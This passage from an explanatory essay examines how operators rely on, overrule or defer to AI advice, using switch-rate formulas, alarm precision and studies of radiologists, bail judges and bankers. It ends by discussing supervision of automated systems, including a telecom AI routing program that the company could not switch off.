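Saberi then rates the damage that each outcome in the confusion matrix could cause the insurance company, on a five-step scale from insignificant to catastrophic. Three of the eight combinations of outcome and operator receive a rating, and Saberi marks the other five as not applicable. With a skeptic, a correctly flagged scam can have minor to catastrophic consequences, because someone who ignores the flag may answer the email. With a delegator, a wrongly flagged email can have insignificant to major consequences (an unpaid bill may lead to a penalty), and a missed scam can have moderate to catastrophic ones.

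The table shows that a system's correct outputs can be the dangerous ones. A company that looked for risk only in the filter's mistakes would miss the risk from the skeptic.

The details of Saberi's ratings are harder to defend. A skeptic who ignores the filter can fall for unflagged scams just as easily as a delegator, yet Saberi gives that cell no rating. If the cell is blank because the filter would not have helped with those emails anyway, then Saberi compares the skeptic with someone who follows the filter, but the delegator with someone who would have spotted the scam without it. The ratings are also very wide, since "minor to catastrophic" covers four of the five steps, and there is no column for interactors.

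Saberi's most serious omission is how often each outcome occurs. Without that, the company cannot tell from severity ratings alone which employee to worry about. Suppose a skeptic recognises 80% of scams unaided and so lets 12 of the 60 through, whichever model the company buys. The skeptic is then safer than Jess with Model A, where she lets 20 through, but more dangerous than Jess with Model B, where she lets two through.

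### When does weighing the advice help?

The comparison with the skeptic required a figure for how good the operator is without the AI. With that figure, one can split every decision into four situations. The operator and the AI may both be right, both be wrong, or only one of them may be right. If they agree, the operator normally keeps the shared answer. If they disagree, two rates decide the outcome. The *good-switch rate* is how often an operator who was wrong changes to the AI's correct answer, and the *bad-switch rate* is how often an operator who was right changes to the AI's wrong one. For decisions with two possible answers, *joint accuracy*, the share of final decisions that are correct, is

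P(both right) + P(only AI right) × good-switch rate + P(only operator right) × (1 − bad-switch rate).

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) calls the good-switch rate "relative AI-reliance" and one minus the bad-switch rate "relative self-reliance". It points out that cases of agreement can't be used to measure reliance, because nobody can tell whether the operator followed the AI or thought the same.

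If an AI system is right 95% of the time, an operator is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, then both are right in 76% of cases, only the AI in 19%, only the operator in 4%, and neither in 1%.

| Operator | Good-switch rate | Bad-switch rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegator | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Skeptic | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Interactor who switches regardless of who is right | 60% | 60% | 89% |
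| Interactor who can often tell who is right | 90% | 40% | 95.5% |

Weighing advice therefore helps only if the operator can tell good advice from bad. An interactor who switches equally often whether the advice is good or bad will always have an accuracy between the skeptic's and the delegator's, and would do better to follow the AI every time. Cases in which only the AI is right are almost five times as common here as cases in which only the operator is, so an interactor who accepts fewer than 79% of the AI's good corrections cannot be more accurate than the delegator, even if they accept no bad ones.

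For the same reason, how often people follow an AI system indicates little about how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI system that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their decisions are all correct if they overrule it exactly when it is wrong, but only a third are correct if they overrule it only when it is right.

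The assumption of independent errors also matters. If the operator in the table were wrong whenever the AI was, the operator could not correct any of the AI's errors, and no interactor could do better than 95%. If the two were never wrong on the same case, an ideal interactor could reach 100%. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses. Mixed groups did better than groups of doctors or of AI models, because people and machines made systematically different errors that cancelled each other out. However, those results came from pooling diagnoses, so nobody had to decide whose answer to believe.

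### How well do operators tell good advice from bad?

On average, people do not judge very well when to switch to an AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When the AI disagreed with people, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right (the good-switch rate) and 20% of the time if it was wrong (the bad-switch rate).

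The AI was right and the person wrong in about 21% of all cases, and the reverse was true in about 13%. People wrongly overruled the AI in about 14 of every hundred decisions and rightly overruled it in about 10, so they would have done slightly better by always following it. Berger and colleagues attribute this to people distinguishing poorly between good and bad advice and, separately, using too little advice overall.

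In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials, but only about 64% of participants' final decisions were correct. Participants overruled correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Richer displays of the advice changed how often people followed it but did not help them recognise when it was wrong.

Clinicians vary much more from task to task. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collects seven studies in which medical professionals gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. The switch rates below are calculated from the paper's published counts.

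| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Good-switch rate | Bad-switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Bleeding risk in endoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |
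| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |

In the last three studies, clinicians working with the AI did better than either clinicians or the AI alone. In the other four, the AI did better than the clinicians, and the combined result fell in between. Campagner and colleagues prove that if operators never change an answer they and the AI agree on, the pair beats the AI only if the operators are right more often than wrong when they overrule it. In the knee study, radiologists who disagreed with the AI kept their own diagnosis 440 times and were right in 202 (46%) of those cases.

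Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that clinicians corrected the AI too readily. In all four failed studies, clinicians rejected most of the AI's correct suggestions and rarely accepted its wrong ones. Because the AI diagnosed more accurately than they did, overriding it caused more errors than it prevented.

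In all seven studies, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which gave them something to defend, so the results don't show that operators are mostly skeptics. Jess reads the filter's verdict first and may never form an opinion of her own. The nutrition experiment by Mei and colleagues was closer to her situation, since participants could consult the AI without answering first. Those who opened a wrong verdict did far worse than those who had not looked.

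The formula also leaves out cases where clinicians change their diagnosis after they and the AI were both right or both wrong. In the spinal X-ray study, clinicians found the right diagnosis in 10 of the 14 cases where both had been wrong, and gave up a correct diagnosis in 16 of the 177 cases where both had been right. Seeing the AI's answer evidently made some of them look again.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed this in trivia tournaments where teams of experienced players each worked with two AI agents. When the humans and the AI both started out wrong, the team still reached the correct answer in 5.5% of cases. Agreement could also mislead the players, who failed to adopt the correct answer in 64.5% of cases where one of the agents confirmed their wrong one.

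### Errors that cost more than others

Joint accuracy counts every error equally, but a company that wants to prevent accidents needs to give more weight to the errors that do more damage. In the earlier calculation, the discerning interactor made 45 errors in 1,000 decisions and the delegator made 50. The interactor's errors consisted of 19 rejections of correct advice, 16 acceptances of wrong advice and 10 cases in which both the operator and the AI were wrong from the start. If the 19 rejected answers were all genuine warnings, and ignoring a warning did ten times as much damage as any other error, the interactor's errors would do 216 units of damage, more than four times the delegator's 50.

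In John's mine, an engineer can make more correct decisions and still be less safe. With the earlier figures, one shift in a thousand is dangerous, and the alarm is right on 99% of both dangerous and safe shifts. An engineer who obeyed every alarm would decide correctly on 99% of shifts, and over 100,000 shifts he would leave miners underground on one of the 100 dangerous ones. An engineer who never evacuated anybody would be right on 99.9% of shifts but would leave miners underground on all 100.

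About 9% of the alarms are real, so ignoring one is a mistake if a missed danger is more than about ten times as bad as an unnecessary evacuation. An engineer who has been through repeated unnecessary evacuations may come to weigh these two harms differently.

### How a system creates skeptics

The chance that an alarm is real is the system's precision, and Bayes' theorem shows how it depends on the *base rate*, the share of cases in which there is danger:

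precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

For the mine, precision is 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999), or 9%. Raising recall to 100%, so that the system caught every danger, would increase precision only to 9.1%. To make half of the alarms genuine, the supplier would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, which means raising *specificity*, the share of safe cases in which the system raises no alarm, from 99% to 99.9%.

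People find this hard to see. In an example from von Felten and colleagues, 1% of the women screened for breast cancer have it, and the mammogram has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Only about 7% of the women who test positive then have cancer. Even doctors often confuse the test's sensitivity with the chance that a woman who tests positive is ill.

John would learn the alarm's precision from experience, without calculating it. If he works 250 shifts a year, he hears two or three alarms a year. There is a 39% chance that his first ten are all false, so after three or four years he may never have heard a real one. He could have joined the company as an interactor, or even a delegator, and become a skeptic because of the alarm.

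Designers usually accept so many false alarms in order to miss as few dangers as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" in safety-critical work, where the alarm threshold is so low that the slightest deviation sets it off. Raising the threshold is one possible remedy, but the system would then miss more dangers.

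*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways of trusting a warning system. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds. *Reliance*, in a narrower sense than usual, means taking no precautions while it is silent. In a perfectly rational operator, false alarms would reduce only compliance, because they make an alarm less informative, and missed dangers would reduce only reliance, because they make silence less informative.

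In practice, operators' compliance and reliance are not independent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. A quarter of them had no alarm, and another quarter had a perfect one. The third group's alarm sounded at all 40 failures but also on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures, so both faulty alarms made 32 errors.

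False alarms hurt performance more than missed failures did. Students who had experienced false alarms took 1.7 seconds to react to a genuine alarm, compared with about 0.4 seconds in the other two groups with alarms. Students with no alarm noticed the same failures in 0.9 seconds. The group with false alarms was also worse than the unaided students at detecting failures, whereas the group whose alarm missed failures was not significantly worse. False alarms reduced students' reliance on the alarm as well as their compliance with it. Even while the alarm was silent, students who knew it gave false alarms tracked the target less well than those with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge.

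The experiment explains only part of John's behaviour, though. The students still responded to 93% of genuine alarms. They had become slow because they checked the gauge first, which is sensible when nearly half of the alarms are false and the gauge is on the same screen. John's alarms were probably false far more often, and he may have had no gauge to check. The experiment was also small, with eight students in each group.

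A larger experiment found the same asymmetry when both kinds of error occurred together. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred images, a task that resembles screening luggage. Before each image, a red or green light gave an automated verdict. When only 75% of the red lights were right, students made no use of the green ones, although 90% of those were right. Changing the accuracy of the green lights had no detectable effect on how students responded to the red ones. In every condition, students did worse than if they had obeyed the lights.

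Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something, and stop trusting the absence of an alarm as soon as the system seems unreliable. Another explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, but in this study students were told after every image whether they had been right, so both kinds of error were equally visible.

Not every study finds that false alarms make people distrust warnings. In Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students kept responding to worthless warnings until the end. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) reports that participants ignored road-hazard warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable, and cites other driving studies in which compliance hardly changed with the number of false alarms. The evidence supports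 a general tendency toward distrust, but nobody can use it to calculate the false-alarm rate at which a particular engineer will start ignoring warnings.

This complicates the choice between the two scam filters. Model B is much safer for Jess as long as she believes it. But a third of its flags are wrong, and she would see about 30 wrong ones every day. If she stopped believing its flags, Model B's high recall would no longer protect her.

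### When do operator and AI together beat both?

The standard answer for the AI systems of a few years ago comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did better than people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

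One research team found that people made an AI system's results worse in one task and better in another. The AI recognised fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone managed 55%, and the two together reached 69%. In a task with bird images, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

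That is plausible, but the formula predicts much of the pattern without it. Let *r* be the number of cases in which only the AI is right, divided by the number in which only the operator is right. It equals 1 when they are equally accurate and rises as the AI gets better. If *g* is the good-switch rate and *b* the bad-switch rate, the pair beats both the operator and the AI when

*b* / *g* < *r* < (1 − *b*) / (1 − *g*).

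With the average rates Berger and colleagues found, *r* must lie between about 0.6 and 1.2. Operators this reluctant to switch can therefore improve on an AI system that is somewhat worse than they are, or about as good, but not on one that is much better. In the example with accuracies of 95% and 80%, *r* is 4.75.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar range from a different mathematical model. If the AI is too strong, bypassing the human gives better results. If it is too weak, people's misuse of its advice can outweigh the benefit, unless the person and the AI draw on largely different information. The more their information overlaps, the narrower the range.

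AI systems have improved greatly since 2023, but the average result has changed little. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for new studies, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, so the shortfall is estimated from a small part of the evidence. It shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The results also vary so much between studies that an employer can infer little about any particular job from the average.

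Despite this shortfall, people still have something to add. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared human and AI judgments on 3,957 items from safety-related tasks. The AI was right on 65.3% of them, and on another 12.7% it was wrong but a committee of people working without it was right. Always choosing the correct judgment between the two would have raised accuracy to 78%. None of the methods the researchers tried achieved this gain consistently, and people who saw the AI's help corrected fewer of its errors.

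Some teams do outperform both the person and the AI working alone. The trivia players studied by Gor and colleagues did so on questions written to be hard for people and machines in different ways. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with recommendations from a language model that received the output of a conventional planning algorithm. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the model without a person and a person with only the algorithm.

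People may also need practice at telling good advice from bad, and most experiments give them none. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten had told participants in at least some conditions whether their decisions were correct. When people received both this feedback and the AI's explanations, the human–AI combination tended to outperform the better of the two working alone (by 0.3 standard deviations, though the estimate is uncertain). With explanations but no feedback, it clearly did worse than the better of the two (by 0.31). None of the studies had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could account for the gap. The fail-safe alarm in John's mine would give him plenty of feedback on false alarms, but only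 about one chance in four years to learn what a real alarm looks like.

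## How much do trained workers differ when they use the same AI?

Saberi's advice assumes that workers differ in lasting ways. Most experiments on people working with AI cannot test this because they report only averages across participants. A few studies of professionals have looked at individuals.

### Who gains from the same software?

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed an experiment in which 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without help from an AI system. Each radiologist read 60 cases from a pool of 324. For 15 possible findings, such as pneumonia or a broken rib, they estimated the chance from 0 to 100 that the patient had it. In the assisted cases they also saw the estimates of an AI model that performs about as well as board-certified radiologists. The reference answer was the average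 estimate of five experienced chest specialists. A radiologist's error is the distance from that reference, so

effect of AI = error without AI − error with AI,

and a positive number means that the AI helped.

Averaged over the 15 findings, the AI's effect ranged from −1.3 points for the radiologist it harmed most to +1.4 points for the one it helped most. On the broadest question, whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from −8.9 to +5.6 points. An effect of one point is not trivial, because without AI, the middle half of the radiologists had average errors within two points of each other.

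The gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The average error fell by less than a tenth of a point, so a hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the AI made no difference to anybody.

Some radiologists must have looked better or worse by luck, since most read only 30 cases with the AI. Yu and colleagues corrected for this by moving each person's result towards the group average, moving less certain results further. The ranges above include this correction. Some of the remaining variation may come from the workplace rather than the person, because the researchers recruited 107 of the radiologists from companies that read X-rays remotely and 33 from a hospital group in Vietnam.

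For any single reading, the quality of the AI's estimate mattered much more than who the reader was, so the same radiologist could do better with the AI on one patient and worse on the next. When the AI was within 20 points of the specialists, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 17 points, although there were only 371 such readings.

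### Five years of overruling an alert

Radiologists in an experiment have little time to get used to the software, so the differences between them might fade with practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows an American hospital system that introduced AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The software looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. When it detects one, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert. The radiologist then makes the diagnosis. The paper compares the software's result with the radiologist's diagnosis on 53,880 scans.

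Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's no-clot results but only 84% of its alerts. They rejected about 30% of alerts in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Individual radiologists still differed widely in the fifth year, when the most resistant 5% rejected about half of their alerts or more and at least a quarter rejected none.

Chance could account for much of this variation, so it is weaker evidence for lasting types of user than it looks. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, and the AI raised an alert on about 11% of scans, so that radiologist would see about seven alerts a year. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting any given alert, about 30% of those who saw seven alerts would reject none, and about 9% would reject three or more, a rejection rate of at least 43%. The published percentiles appear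 to be raw rates, without the kind of correction that Yu and colleagues made. They also describe each year separately, so the radiologists who rejected most alerts in the fifth year may not be the same ones who did so in the first.

A high rejection rate also doesn't show that a radiologist is making mistakes, because the study has no independent record of which patients had a clot. The closest substitute is a second scan, which about 4% of patients had within 30 days. Where the radiologist had rejected the AI's alert on the first scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed on the second scan that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. These percentages probably describe only a few dozen patients, and a clot can form or dissolve within a month. Where the radiologist had found a clot that the AI had not, both reported no clot on 54% of second scans, but the treatment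 may simply have worked. It is therefore unclear whether the radiologists who reject half of their alerts are stubborn or correct.

### When is it a mistake to overrule an algorithm?

Courts keep records of what defendants did afterwards, which makes it easier to check decisions against outcomes. But an outcome shows that a judge made a mistake only if the judge was trying to prevent that outcome. In 2002 Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The score came from a simple points checklist and predicted whether the person would be convicted of another serious crime. For the quarter of offenders with the lowest risk, it came with a recommendation that the judge avoid a prison or jail sentence, or at least shorten it.

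*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed that recommendation in only 44% of cases. The score did influence them, since defendants who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it. But judges also consistently departed from the score in favor of younger defendants. Among defendants with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines, they were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to lock up those under 23.

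If the only purpose of a sentence were to prevent crime, leniency toward high-risk young defendants would be underreliance on the risk score. Youth is among the best predictors of reoffending. In Virginia's score, being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more previous incarcerations add only nine. But courts have long considered young people less to blame for their crimes, so a judge who is lenient with a 20-year-old may have predicted the risk accurately and decided that something else mattered more. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research overstated judges' errors because it mistook such choices for bad predictions.

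Bail decisions are a clearer test because judges are legally required to consider only whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large city on the US East Coast. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

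A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court, and this could simply reflect a more lenient policy. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with the 80% whom the algorithm considers least risky:

difference = misconduct rate among defendants the judge released − misconduct rate among the same share of defendants with the lowest scores.

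A positive difference means that the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have. The second rate is hard to measure, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court's rota assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the judges dealt with similar defendants. The researchers could use the records of judges who released nearly everyone to estimate what would have happened if the others had done the same.

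An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, and 69% of judges would have done better by releasing the same share of defendants at random. The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm, but the standard error is 6 percentage points, so the true number could be close to zero.

The evidence that the judges differ is stronger than the evidence on how many of them are good. Angelova and colleagues divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and compared results for the 54 judges who had at least 100 cases in each. If luck alone had produced the differences, the two results would be uncorrelated, but their correlation was 0.64 after an adjustment for statistical noise. This is the most direct evidence among the studies discussed here that professionals have lasting differences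 in how well they use an algorithm.

Human discretion sometimes does little harm to accuracy. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, asked 27 bankers at a large German savings bank to advise customers on whether to invest in personal loans. Each banker assessed ten loans, saw the AI's estimate of the risk and then gave a final recommendation. The loans were real and had already been repaid or defaulted on, so the researchers could check the recommendations against the outcomes. The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's 30% of the time but were only 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a gap that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

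Each loan decision had two possible answers, so a banker who disagreed with the AI was right whenever the AI was wrong. The bankers disagreed on 30% of loans and lowered accuracy by 3 points, which means they corrected the AI on about 13.5% of all loans and introduced errors on about 16.5%. They were right in roughly 45% of their disagreements, which is close to chance and explains why their final say hardly affected accuracy. However, the sample was small, and the reported p-value is compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2.

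In the second stage of the study, bank customers followed the advice more closely when they knew that a banker had worked on it with the AI, and they made more money as a result. Giving a human the final say can therefore help even if it doesn't make the advice more accurate, provided that the advice is good.

### What do the better users do differently?

Experience explains very little of the difference between workers in any of these studies. In Yu and colleagues' study, none of years of practice, specialty in chest imaging, or familiarity with AI tools predicted which radiologists would benefit. When the researchers combined all three, the radiologists predicted to gain more gained slightly less than the others. Experience was also unrelated to how often radiologists rejected clot alerts and to how well judges performed compared with the algorithm.

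Other background characteristics are not much better at predicting how well workers use AI. Female radiologists rejected 12% of clot alerts and male radiologists 18%, a difference that just reaches statistical significance. Bail judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. But that was the only significant relationship among the eight characteristics tested, and when eight characteristics unrelated to performance are tested, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

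Skill at the job is a good guide to how accurate someone will be with AI, but not to how much the AI will help them. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists who were more accurate without AI remained more accurate with it. When they measured skill on one set of cases and the benefit from AI on another, the two were not significantly related. When they used the same unassisted readings for both measures, each extra point of unassisted error appeared to bring a gain of about 0.36 points. This method is misleading because a radiologist who happens to do badly on the unassisted cases will both look weak and seem to improve with the AI. A manager who compares staff this way could wrongly conclude that the weakest gain most.

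The bail judges differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The better and the worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, for defendants with similar scores and similar criminal records. But the worse judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong sign of risk. They were also more willing to release people whose case reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

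Dividing users into skeptics, interactors and delegators would put the good and bad judges in the same type, because the division depends on how far someone follows the AI. An employer who counted overrides would not have found the difference between them either.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often each of the radiologists who looked for clots moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert. The group that did this least (for 8% of alerts) and the group that did it most (45%) both rejected about 19% of alerts, while a group in between (26%) rejected 9%. The researchers suggest that the first group mostly ignored the alerts, while the second examined them and found reasons to disagree. If so, radiologists who ignore the AI and radiologists who check it carefully can reject alerts at the same rate. However, this interpretation is based on cursor movements, and a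 radiologist can study an image without moving the cursor over it.

Trust varies a great deal too. In a survey of Virginia judges that Stevenson and Doleac cite, about half said they always or almost always considered the risk score, while 38% relied mainly on their own experience. When Stevenson and Doleac looked separately at the half of judges whose sentences responded most to the score, they found no sign that reoffending fell in those courts either.

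### Workload, incentives and fear of blame

How a person treats an AI system also depends on the circumstances. A radiologist with a long queue may accept an alert because disputing it takes time, or dismiss it because checking it takes time. After the clot detector arrived, the number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while the rate of rejected alerts fell. The heavier workload may have made radiologists more likely to accept alerts, but they may equally have learned that the alerts were usually right, or worried about liability if they wrongly rejected one. The software's interface also improved during those years, and some of the staff changed.

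Radiologists rejected 18.5% of the AI's alerts during the day, 16.3% in the evening and 15.4% at night, but the differences were not significant. Weekends hardly differed from weekdays. These results don't support the idea that tired or hurried radiologists use the AI differently, but time of day is a crude measure of workload, since a night shift can be quiet. None of these studies varied workload or time pressure experimentally, so they cannot show how much either contributes to overreliance or underreliance.

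The evidence on accountability is better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that shortly before a vote, bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to their usual practice soon after it. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions.

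A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright argues that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If a release goes wrong, a judge who followed the algorithm's advice can point to it instead of having to answer for the decision alone.

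The same motive may explain an odd result from Virginia. The state also introduced a score for sex offenders, which could only lengthen the recommended sentence. Yet people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have protected judges from blame for being lenient. Stevenson and Doleac consider this the best explanation, but they did not test it directly.

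Paying people for correct decisions could counteract the incentive to protect themselves from criticism. The German bankers received ten euros for each correct recommendation out of two chosen at random, which may have encouraged them to think about the AI's estimate. However, they all had the same incentive, so the study cannot show whether it helped.

Sometimes the operator lacks the means to act on the advice. Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that Virginia judges kept low-risk offenders out of prison more often in counties with alternatives such as mental health treatment. A judge in a county without them might seem to distrust the risk score but have nowhere else to send the offender.

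### Is the worker blamed for the work?

Human factors specialists have long objected to explaining failures by the kind of person who was on duty. Someone always handled the alert last and can be blamed, but an investigation that stops there leaves the cause in place. For example, blaming an analyst for Capita's late response would still leave only one analyst on each shift. Blaming a type of person also suits the employer because retraining or replacing one person costs less than hiring a second analyst or fixing an alarm that is usually false.

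The election study supports this objection. A judge observed only in the weeks before the vote would have seemed to defer to algorithms, but would not have seemed to a month or two later. The median radiologist went from rejecting about a fifth of clot alerts to rejecting none, within the same hospital system. In Virginia, most sentences follow guilty pleas, often negotiated with a prosecutor, so part of what looks like a judge's attitude to the score may be the prosecutor's.

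People differ even when they do the same work. The bail judges applied the same law, used the same algorithm and read the same kind of report. Angelova and colleagues compared them within the same shifts and periods, which removes much of the difference between a busy night and a quiet morning. The judges' results still differed, and the differences persisted from one half of their cases to the other.

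The judges also differed in how much outside events affected their decisions. Occasionally, a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, which is almost no evidence about the next, unrelated defendant. Yet over the following four shifts, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate did not measurably change.

This reply shows that individuals matter, but not that they matter most. Conditions that all the judges share may explain why most of them do badly, even though they cannot explain why some do better than others. The judges usually decide from a written report before they see the defendant, and the hearing rarely lasts five minutes. If the court replaced one of its worse judges with another chosen at random from the same group, the replacement would also do worse than the algorithm about nine times in ten.

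## What changes when the AI acts and the worker only supervises?

In these studies, nothing happened until the judges, radiologists or bankers decided. In automatic mode, the system acts first, and its action stands unless somebody intervenes. For example, a filter deletes an email, or a program assigns the week's shifts.

When the AI acts and the worker only supervises, ignoring the system lets its decision go ahead instead of blocking it. If the alert system in John's mine had started the evacuation itself, the miners would have left even if he had ignored it. But every false alarm would also have emptied the mine, unless John was watching and able to stop the evacuation.

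### Saberi's scenarios

Saberi argues that a company should check a system much more strictly before letting it act alone, and that the check may lead the company to return the system to advisory mode. For each type of user, Saberi draws a tree of scenarios that branches on whether the company was right to automate the task, whether the worker has the authority to override the system, and whether a worker with that authority uses it. Saberi expects accidents to be worse when the task was unsuitable for automation or when the worker cannot stop the system.

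Saberi thinks the trees for skeptics and delegators are "pretty similar" because neither group naturally interacts with the system. We can test this with invented figures. Suppose a worker gets 80% of cases right alone, and the company has automated the task with either a good system or a poor one. The table shows the share of cases that end correctly.

| Worker | System right 95% of the time | System right 70% of the time |
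|---|---|---|
| Anyone who cannot override it | 95% | 70% |
| Delegator who lets it run | 95% | 70% |
| Skeptic who pays it no attention | 95% | 70% |
| Skeptic who switches it off | 80% | 80% |
| Interactor who corrects half of its errors and changes nothing else | 97.5% | 85% |

Saberi is right about skeptics who complain about a system but leave it on. But people who distrust a system have the most reason to switch it off. If they do, they get worse results than a delegator if the company was right to automate, and better results if it was wrong.

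Some workers are skeptical of automation and override it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge links this to skill, which gives workers status and confidence that they can take over, but does not report whether the plant ran better or worse at night. Target's security team similarly turned off automatic deletion of malware.

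Saberi also assumes that a worker who opposes the system's decision lowers the risk. This is true only if the worker mostly stops wrong actions, but in four of the studies that Campagner and colleagues collected, clinicians overruled a more accurate AI.

### When nobody can stop the system

In early 2018 an Australian telecommunications company began sending all its network faults through an AI program, and expected this to cut operating costs by more than a quarter. The program could fix a fault remotely, send out a technician or pass the case to a person. Within weeks the company realised that the program was sending far too many technicians, the costly last resort. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 194* records an allegation that the automation team could not stop the program.

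*A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (AI Incident Database, 2020) explains why the company kept using the faulty program. Either every fault went through the program or none did, so switching it off would have sent all the work back to human operators, whom the company had already let go to save money. The company kept the program running during a repair project that lasted more than a year, and allegedly wasted about $11 million.

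The story comes from a single author, who claims to have seen it up close but does not name the company. If it is accurate, Saberi's question about authority is too simple. The engineers may well have had permission to stop the program, but the company had nobody left to do the program's work. They also had no way to switch it off only for the faults it handled badly, which was a design failure. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) describes such failures as a common source of trouble.

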